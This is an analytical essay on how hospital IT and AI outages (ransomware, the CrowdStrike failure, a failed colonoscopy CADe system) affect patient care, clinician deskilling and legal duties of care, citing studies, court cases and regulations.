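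Shorter outages may do less harm. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, studied the 2017 attack, which security researchers halted within a day. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, but the study found no difference in mortality between the week of the attack and the baseline, as Dameff, Tully and colleagues note in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023). However, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017. This was an association across hospitals, and hospitals with outdated computers may have had other problems that raised their death rates.

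### Crowding at the hospitals next door

When a cyberattack forces a hospital to turn ambulances away, nearby hospitals have to treat the patients. Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments in San Diego near a group of four hospitals that was attacked in May 2021. They compared 19,857 visits over three four-week periods, before, during and after the attack.

| Measure at the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
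|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Alerts for suspected stroke | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan for suspected stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

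Staff scanned stroke patients as quickly as before, although they had many more of them. The study did not compare the results with departments elsewhere, and daily visits were still about 10% higher after the attack than before it, so other causes may explain part of the increase. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals in their much larger study.

Both neighbouring departments had working computers throughout. What they lacked was space and staff, which better unaided skill would not have supplied.

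### The CrowdStrike failure and the Synnovis attack

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Technicians had to repair each machine in person. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, estimated the effect on American hospitals by repeatedly checking whether the hospitals' online services responded.

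Researchers detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most hospital services for which they measured recovery were back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48 hours. The update almost certainly caused the failures, since connections to hospital records failed 128 times that day, compared with about six times a day beforehand.

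Tully and colleagues did not ask clinicians what had happened or measure patients' outcomes. A service that seemed to be down from outside the hospital might still have worked inside it, and staff may have had workarounds for services that were down. The study also included only hospitals that used records software from one company, Epic.

An attack on a single supplier can do as much damage as an attack on a hospital. On 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, which ran laboratory tests for hospitals and general practices in south-east London. About a month later, the area's laboratories were still working at 54% of their earlier capacity, HTN reported. By late September, the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to unvalidated figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024).

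NHS England said in July that hospitals had also used more type O blood than usual. In an emergency, staff can give type O negative to almost anyone without matching it first. This is a sound way to work without a laboratory, but it uses up scarce blood that other patients need.

One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). Claims Journal (2025) described it as the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death. The finding does not establish that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time.

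The BBC also cited HSJ's count of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with one case of severe harm and 14 of moderate harm. The count includes only incidents that staff noticed and reported, and it might take years to discover that a postponed appointment delayed a diagnosis.

### Working by hand

During the San Diego attack, clinicians at the affected hospitals went back to paper. According to SecureWorld (2024), staff without electronic records may not know a patient's medicines or allergies, and someone has to carry laboratory results to the ward. Nurses who normally watch several patients' monitors from one desk have to go from bed to bed. McGlave and colleagues write that emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington State reportedly called 911 for help during a 2022 attack because they had more patients than they could care for.

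Better unaided skill would help with some of these problems much more than others:

| What staff lose | What they do instead | What can go wrong | Would better unaided skill help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Ask the patient or family and write on paper | An unconscious patient cannot report an allergy | A little, by asking the right questions |
| Automatic drug checks | Work out doses and interactions themselves | Nobody remembers a rare interaction | Yes, if they know what else the patient takes |
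| Laboratory links | Telephone or carry results | The result comes late or goes to the wrong ward | Only in deciding which patients cannot wait |
| Central monitoring | Check each patient at the bedside | A patient deteriorates between visits | Yes, in recognising early signs |
| AI image analysis | Read the image alone | The reader misses what the software would have marked | Yes, if the image is still available |

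AI puts skill at risk mainly in the case shown in the last row. A hospital could prepare for the other cases with printed medication lists, spare telephones and extra staff, but these cannot replace an endoscopist's ability to spot flat adenomas.

Staff who have only ever used electronic systems might cope worse on paper, which would be a form of never-skilling. The ransomware and CrowdStrike studies did not test this, because they did not compare these staff with colleagues who had learned on paper. A hospital could compare prescribing errors in the two groups during the same outage, although the staff who learned on paper would also have more clinical experience.

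Paper records were unreliable too. In *No paper, but the same routines*, a study of two Norwegian hospitals that had given up paper records, one senior doctor estimated that paper notes had been missing 10% to 20% of the time at night. The doctors interviewed found short outages of the electronic system hectic, but none had seen them cause problems for patients.

Hospitals seem less confident about long outages than short ones. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) describes a 2026 survey by the market research firm Black Book Research of 284 people who buy security systems for European hospitals. Of these, 59% were confident that their hospital could operate safely for 24 hours without its main records, but only 14% were confident about 72 hours. A quarter said their hospital had run a full downtime simulation in the past year. The respondents knew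 more about computers than about patient care, but their answers suggest that many clinicians will first practise working without their systems during a real emergency.

### Losing only the AI

None of these studies separates the effect of losing an AI tool from the effect of losing everything else. The closest evidence comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, in which CADe was off on scheduled days while the rest of the clinic worked normally. Tanner reported that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference in New York that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". That discomfort might make clinicians more careful as well as less accurate.

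If hospitals recorded exactly when an AI tool failed, researchers could compare patients treated during each unplanned outage with those treated just before and after it. A server fault is unlikely to coincide with a change in the mix of patients, so a sudden fall in detection would probably be due to losing the tool.

If endoscopists find fewer adenomas when computer-aided detection (CADe) fails, they have not necessarily lost skill. Suppose they found adenomas in 30% of patients before they had CADe, 38% with it and 30% when it failed. They would have lost only the software's help. If they found adenomas in only 24% during the outage, that would suggest that their unaided performance had declined or that the surprise had disrupted their work. Hospitals can make this comparison only if they measured detection before introducing the software.

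### When the tool keeps running but gets worse

In an outage, the endoscopist knows she has to rely on herself. In silent degradation, a tool keeps running but becomes less accurate, perhaps because the hospital has bought new cameras or started treating different patients. CADe might keep drawing boxes around ordinary adenomas while missing more of the flat ones. She gets no warning to look harder, so she needs the skill to override the software as well as to work without it.

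The best-known example of an unnoticed failure is Epic's warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system missed two-thirds of cases. Sánchez reports that its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means it would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Only 12% of the sepsis system's alerts were correct. Sánchez's figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays would involve sepsis. The system would flag 22 of those cases, miss 44, and raise about 159 false alarms. Staff would soon notice the false alarms, but they would have no alert to question when the system missed a case.

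The evaluation measured accuracy over only one period, so it does not show whether the system had got worse or had performed poorly from the start. There is better evidence of a change in April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts because the arrival of COVID-19 patients was causing too many false ones. Staff could notice this fault because it produced so many alerts.

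Epic overhauled the system in 2022, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the software on their own patients' data before using it. The AUC of 0.63 therefore describes the original version. A good result for the new version at one hospital would be weak evidence of how well it works at another, because each hospital may be running a differently trained system.

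The new version also relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. When a system uses such orders to predict sepsis, its alerts partly reflect what the doctor already suspects. If doctors began waiting for an alert before suspecting sepsis, the system would lose that information and become less accurate as they came to depend on it.

Deskilling could make silent degradation harder to detect in colonoscopy too. A hospital might monitor CADe by recording what share of removed adenomas the software had marked. Suppose CADe marks 90 of every 100 adenomas, and a new camera reduces that to 70. If skilled endoscopists find all the marked adenomas and 60% of the unmarked ones, the recorded share would fall from 94% to 80%, which should prompt someone to investigate. If they had lost skill and found only 10% of the unmarked ones, the share would fall from 99% to 96%, so the hospital's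 figures would look almost normal even though the software had got just as much worse.

To avoid relying on its endoscopists in this way, the hospital could regularly run CADe on a fixed set of recordings in which experts had already marked every adenoma. This would reveal a faulty software update. To detect problems with new cameras or different patients, the hospital would also have to keep adding recent recordings, and it would need people who could still find adenomas without AI to label them.

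## What professionals and institutions owe patients during an outage

An endoscopist whose computer-aided detection (CADe) system fails still owes her patients competent care. No court appears to have ruled on a claim over the loss of an AI tool, so the standard has to come from older law, which compares a doctor with a competent colleague in the same circumstances and makes little allowance for an emergency she could have foreseen and trained for. Hospitals must also prepare for downtime, but the main rules do not require them to find out what staff can do without AI.

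### Three possible comparisons

Suppose that the endoscopist carries on after CADe fails and leaves a flat, pale patch that turns out to be an adenoma. A court could compare her with any of three colleagues:

| Colleague | Question for the expert witness | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Competent at working unaided | Would she have recognised the patch? | The patient wins if the patch was recognisable. |
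| Competent, but used to AI | Would she have recognised it on a day without AI? | The court excuses a loss of skill that most colleagues share. |
| Competent, and facing an emergency | Was the decision reasonable with so little time and warning? | The court excuses some mistakes made under pressure. |

Existing law mostly supports the first comparison. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading oxygen readings. The Court of Appeal held that the standard of care depends on the post a doctor fills, not on the doctor's experience. An endoscopist who trained with CADe and never learned to work without it therefore could not ask for a lower standard on that ground.

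The first two comparisons would converge if most endoscopists came to depend on CADe, because the ordinary colleague's unaided skill would have declined too. The law does not settle what courts should do in that case.

Even then, a patient could criticise the endoscopist's decision to start the examination. If she knew that she often missed flat adenomas without CADe, a court might find that decision negligent, whether or not a typical colleague would also have missed the patch.

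### When an emergency lowers the standard

In American law, the emergency doctrine applies to someone who suddenly faces a danger she did not cause. Courts do not require her to show the same judgement as a person with time to think. They disagree about whether doctors can rely on the doctrine.

The closest case to a failed AI tool, *Sutherlin ex rel. Estate of Sutherlin v. Fenenga* (Donnelly, 1991), concerned an anaesthesia machine. A 16-year-old died after knee surgery. An extra disk in the machine had blocked a valve, and the trapped air ruptured his lung. The jury awarded his family $3.2 million, which the trial judge reduced. The New Mexico Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because the judge should have told the jury about the emergency doctrine.

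The doctrine might still not have protected the anaesthetist, because it covers only a doctor who faces the danger "without negligence on his part". The family had evidence that the same machine had malfunctioned in an earlier operation, and they claimed that she had not checked it properly. Donnelly left it to the new jury to decide whether her own negligence had contributed to the emergency.

New York takes a narrower view. In *Crayton v Sher* (2018), a patient died after mucus blocked the breathing tube in her neck. The anaesthetist tried other measures before replacing the tube, which took about 30 seconds. A jury cleared him after hearing about the emergency doctrine, but the state's Appellate Division ordered a new trial. It held that he had not faced a "sudden and unforeseen condition", because such blockages were foreseeable and he was trained to deal with them.

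North Carolina's Court of Appeals went further in *Wiggins v. East Carolina Health-Chowan* (2014), a birth injury case. It held that the doctrine does not apply to medical negligence at all, because the professional standard already accounts for the circumstances, including emergencies. The difference may matter less than it seems, since an expert in North Carolina can still testify that a competent doctor would have had only seconds to decide. English courts also treat an emergency as one of the circumstances. One of the judges in *Wilsher* said that courts should not be quick to find negligence when an emergency forces someone to do too many things at once.

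Two lawyers quoted in Relias Media's *New York Case Law Debates Emergency Doctrine* argue that training should not automatically rule out the emergency doctrine. They point out that first responders also train for emergencies, yet the law still gives them some leeway. Awkwardly, the New York rule could treat a doctor more leniently because nobody had prepared her. That leniency would not help a hospital accused of failing to prepare her.

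The doctrine fits an outage poorly under any of these approaches. Nobody can predict when a server will fail, but a hospital whose systems have failed before could hardly call the next failure unforeseen. CADe failures also seldom put anyone in immediate danger, because the endoscopist can pause the examination and think. The doctrine would fit better if software that flags strokes failed at night while a patient was in the scanner. Even then, it would more easily protect a clinician who made a mistake in the first hour of the outage than one who made it in the second week.

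### From carrying on to telling the patient

Professional rules treat the problem as one of competence. The General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* (2024) requires British doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence. The American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics* tells physicians to watch for environmental and other factors that may compromise their ability to bring appropriate skills to a patient's care. The failure of an AI tool is such a factor for a doctor who depends on it.

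The endoscopist's simplest choice is to continue unaided, which is within the rules if she is still competent without CADe. But she needs some way of knowing whether she is. The American code encourages physicians to use well-designed self-assessment tools and feedback from colleagues. A recent record of her unaided ADR would be better evidence than her own confidence.

She could also slow down. The British rules require doctors to assess patients adequately, and without CADe an adequate inspection may take longer. Extra time helps if she was relying on the software to catch what she hurried past, but it helps less if she looks straight at a flat adenoma and no longer recognises it. Slowing down also means seeing fewer patients, so the clinic has to shorten her list or she will rush the last few.

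If extra time is not enough, she can ask a second reader to watch the screen with her. Both sets of rules tell doctors to consult colleagues when appropriate, and doing so can protect them legally. In *Wilsher*, the junior doctor was not negligent, because he had asked a more senior colleague to check the catheter. The senior doctor was negligent for failing to notice the mistake. But a second reader who has used CADe for just as long may miss the same patches, so the clinic should choose someone with good results without it.

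Postponing a routine examination is often the safest option, but British doctors must also arrange suitable care promptly. Waiting may harm a patient with rectal bleeding more than the software would help her. The doctor remains responsible for a patient she sends home. In the anaesthesia case, the jury had to consider whether the doctor had abandoned the boy by leaving him in the recovery room to start another operation. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a doctor can withdraw from a case only after reasonable notice. By the same reasoning, an endoscopist who cancels an examination should make sure that someone books another.

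A transfer can avoid the delay if a colleague or another hospital has working equipment. The General Medical Council expects doctors to refer patients when this serves the patient's needs. In the United States, an emergency department that wants to transfer an unstable patient usually needs a doctor to certify that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the receiving hospital must have room and agree to take the patient. During a regional ransomware attack, the nearest hospital may already be overcrowded.

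The patient may be entitled to know about the outage, whatever the doctor decides. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. Waiting a week for CADe could be a reasonable alternative, but in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the court held that responsible medical opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable. Roughly half of American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, and most of the others require them to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

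No settled rule requires doctors to tell patients when software is down. A doctor who knows she does noticeably worse without it has a strong reason to tell the patient, but the reason is weak if her results hardly change. A useful explanation would be specific, such as "The software that helps me find growths isn't working today. I can examine you without it, or we can rebook you for next week."

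### What hospitals have to plan for

The security rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on the privacy of medical records, requires American hospitals to have a contingency plan. According to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2018), hospitals must back up patient data, plan how to restore it and plan how to operate in an emergency. The rule also covers testing the plan and identifying the most important applications.

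Despite its name, the emergency plan has the narrow purpose of keeping critical processes going "for protection of the security of electronic protected health information" (UConn policy, 2024). A hospital could meet that requirement by protecting its data, even if its doctors struggled to read scans. The wording does not mention AI tools or what staff can do without them.

Testing is not strictly compulsory either. The University at Buffalo's *Contingency Plan Testing and Revision Policy* classes it as "addressable", meaning that an organisation must do it if it is reasonable and appropriate, or record why it is not and adopt a suitable alternative. HHS's inspector general surveyed hospitals about a decade ago, and almost all reported having a written plan for losing their electronic records. About two-thirds said their plan covered all four HIPAA requirements in the survey, one of which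 was testing and revision.

In January 2025, the department proposed a stricter rule that would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable measures. It would also require hospitals to test their contingency plans every year and have procedures for restoring certain critical systems within 72 hours. The proposal's explanatory text discussed AI mainly as software that handles patient data, not as something clinicians might have to work without.

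That revision has stalled. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. According to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026), the new date is a planning estimate, and the existing rule continues to apply.

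Other American rules and guidance deal more directly with patient care. Medicare's emergency preparedness rule requires hospitals to run at least two exercises a year and show that staff know the emergency procedures. In a 2023 safety alert, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, advised them to prepare for critical technology to be offline for four weeks or longer. The SAFER Guides, federal checklists for the safe use of electronic records, have recommended unannounced downtime drills at least once a year.

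The Joint Commission also published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. They recommend that hospitals monitor the quality of their AI tools, report safety events and train staff. The guidance's seven elements do not include a test of how well clinicians work when the tools are off.

NHS England requires hospital trusts to maintain business continuity plans and rehearse for emergencies. Its framework calls for a communications exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year and a live exercise every three years. A separate clinical safety standard, DCB0160, requires organisations to identify the hazards of any health software they introduce and record how they will control those hazards. A trust installing CADe should therefore consider what happens when the software fails, and it could list lost skill as a hazard. But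 the standard predates current clinical AI and does not require the trust to measure clinicians' unaided detection rates.

A hospital can thus pass a downtime drill if its nurses find the paper forms and its managers answer their phones. To learn whether an endoscopist can still find flat adenomas without CADe, it would have to switch the system off or give her recordings to mark. None of these rules requires either. A patient could still argue that a reasonable hospital would have tested its staff, but if few hospitals do so, custom would favour the hospital.

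### *Kidd v. Springhill Medical Center*

The best-known lawsuit over care during an outage concerns a birth in Mobile, Alabama. Teiranni Kidd entered Springhill Medical Center on 16 July 2019, when a ransomware attack had disabled many of its systems. According to the Associated Press (2021), her daughter, Nicko Silar, was born the next day with the umbilical cord around her neck and severe brain damage, and died after months of intensive care.

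Nurses normally monitored the babies' heart rates both in the delivery room and on a large screen at their station. The lawsuit alleged that the attack had left them without the station screen, so information about the baby's distress never reached the obstetrician, Katelyn Parnell. Schneier, in *A Death Due to Ransomware*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that Parnell texted the nurse manager to say she would have performed a caesarean had she seen the readout, and wrote "This was preventable" in another message.

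According to HIPAA Journal, Kidd also claimed that the hospital had not told her about the attack and that she would have gone elsewhere if it had. The hospital answered that any blame lay with Parnell, who knew about the attack. Parnell denied doing anything that harmed the baby, according to the Associated Press' *Suit blames baby's death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital*.

The parties settled on 15 April 2024, two weeks before the trial was due to start. *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* (McGee, 2024) reports that a month later, Kidd's lawyers told the court that the hospital was refusing to pay and had demanded new terms. The settlement amount is blacked out in the court papers.

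The case settled, so no jury decided whether the outage caused the baby's death, whether the hospital should have warned Kidd or sent her elsewhere, or how much an obstetrician should do to make up for a missing display. No one decided which of the three colleagues in the table was the right comparison for Parnell, either.

The case would also have been an imperfect precedent for deskilling. It did not involve AI, and Parnell's texts suggest she believed she could have interpreted the heart trace if she had seen it. The alleged failure was mainly in monitoring and communication. A closer case would involve a doctor who saw the trace but could not read it because software had always read it for her.

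Rachel Rose, a lawyer not involved in the case, told McGee that similar lawsuits may be rare because patients find it hard to prove causation. After a 2020 cyberattack on a hospital in Düsseldorf, early reports linked a patient's death to the disruption, but later findings did not support a direct link. Steven Teppler, another lawyer not involved in the case, predicts that claims about failed cybersecurity will be easier to litigate than malpractice. It may be easier to prove that a hospital neglected its computers, but an injured patient must still show that working computers would have changed the outcome.

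### Lawsuits since then

A much larger group of claims followed the May 2025 ransomware attack on Kettering Health, an Ohio hospital network that lost its computer systems for more than two weeks. Journal-News' *Kettering Health faces hundreds of lawsuits stemming from 2025 cyberattack* reports more than 200 lawsuits over disrupted care. The lead claimant, Mishelle Holder, alleges that she could not refill her pain medication after surgery on a blocked artery. Others claim the attack delayed cancer screening. One woman with pancreatic cancer had her chemotherapy postponed by two weeks, according to WHIO-TV's *More than 200 lawsuits filed against Kettering Health Network following breach* (2026).

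In the complaint, Holder accuses Kettering of having no adequate plan for a "foreseeable cyberattack". If a court agrees that the attack was foreseeable, Kettering will find it harder to rely on the emergency doctrine. The claims are still allegations, and Kettering does not comment on pending litigation.

Most of these patients are suing over delayed care. Of 44 complaints that lawyers had combined by March, 37 alleged delay and eight alleged denial of care, with one alleging both, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Kettering Health faces 44 lawsuits over cyberattack*. A hospital that postpones all care during an outage may therefore avoid claims that it treated patients badly without computers but face claims that it treated them too late.

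The 2024 cyberattack on Ascension, a system with 140 hospitals, produced clearer examples of danger to patients. A neonatal nurse with two decades in his unit told KFF Health News that he nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing. But the main lawsuit concerns stolen data. In September 2025, a federal judge in Missouri let patients pursue claims of negligence and negligence per se, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ascension Health Patients Advance Lawsuit Over 2024 Data Breach* (2025). Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law itself counts as a breach of duty.

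Another federal judge in Missouri dismissed both kinds of claim in April 2026, in a case against a Kansas obstetrics provider. According to Legal Newsline's *Judge allows key claims in medical provider data breach suit*, she found that HIPAA gives patients no private right to sue that could support negligence per se under Missouri law. Neither ruling concerned a contingency plan, but if other courts follow the second, a patient harmed during downtime could not win simply by proving that the hospital neglected the plan HIPAA requires. The patient might still offer the requirement as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

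Hospitals may try to recover their losses from suppliers. Indiana University Health and Tampa General Hospital sued the payment company Change Healthcare in February 2026 over a 2024 cyberattack, and Tampa General alleged that the company had failed to maintain adequate backup systems (Becker's Hospital Review, *IU Health, Tampa General sue Change Healthcare over 2024 cyberattack fallout*). A hospital could make a similar claim against the supplier of a failed AI tool if the contract promised a backup. But the Change Healthcare lawsuits concern billing, and a supplier contract would not remove the hospital's own duties to patients.

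### A colonoscopy list without CADe

Suppose an American endoscopist has ten patients booked, and the CADe processor fails during the sixth colonoscopy, but the camera still works. Of the four patients waiting, one has had rectal bleeding and three are due for routine screening.

An endoscopist first needs to know how good she is without the software. In 2024, American gastroenterology societies set a standard of at least 35% for the adenoma detection rate (ADR) across men and women, but no separate minimum for work without computer-aided detection (CADe). Suppose that last year she found adenomas in 160 of the 400 patients she examined with CADe (40%) and in 25 of the 100 she examined without it (25%). Her overall ADR was 37%, so she met the standard, although her unaided rate was ten points below it. Allowing for chance, her true unaided rate is probably between about 17% and 34%, if the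 two groups of patients were similar.

These figures give her reason to doubt that she should carry on as normal. They do not prove that she would miss any particular adenoma, and falling below the standard is not in itself negligence.

The sixth patient is already sedated, with the camera inside him, so she cannot ask him to choose. Stopping would waste his preparation and expose him to a second procedure. She should usually finish, but slow down, look again at anything doubtful and ask a colleague with good unaided results to watch. Her notes should record when CADe failed and which parts of the colon she had already inspected. Afterwards, she can tell the patient what happened and recommend an earlier repeat colonoscopy if she could not inspect part of the colon properly.

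If a colleague next door has working CADe and room on his list, he should take the patient with rectal bleeding. If nobody can, the endoscopist has to weigh an imperfect examination today against a delay that could allow a cancer to grow. Going ahead may well be more defensible if she has a second reader beside her and the patient gives informed consent.

The three screening patients can wait more safely, but some may never come back. If she examined 100 such patients unaided, she would expect to find adenomas in 25. If she postponed them all and CADe was working when they returned, she would expect to find adenomas in 40% of those who came. She would therefore find adenomas in more patients by postponing if fewer than 37.5% failed to return. For a colleague who finds adenomas in 34% of patients without CADe and 40% with it, the threshold is only 15%.

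The calculation leaves out the inconvenience of a second bowel preparation and any harm from the delay. It also assumes that patients who return are as likely to have adenomas as those who don't. But it suggests that whether to go ahead depends on the endoscopist as well as the patient. Her colleague can reasonably offer to proceed that afternoon, while she has more reason to recommend rebooking or a transfer. The clinic should tell each patient about the failure before sedation, and anyone who postpones should have a new date before going home.

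That afternoon's results will be weak evidence of whether she chose well, because even an endoscopist with a true ADR of 35% will find no adenomas in four patients about 18% of the time. A lawyer would learn more by asking whether the clinic had measured unaided ADR, whether anyone had the authority to shorten the list, and whether the same processor had failed before.
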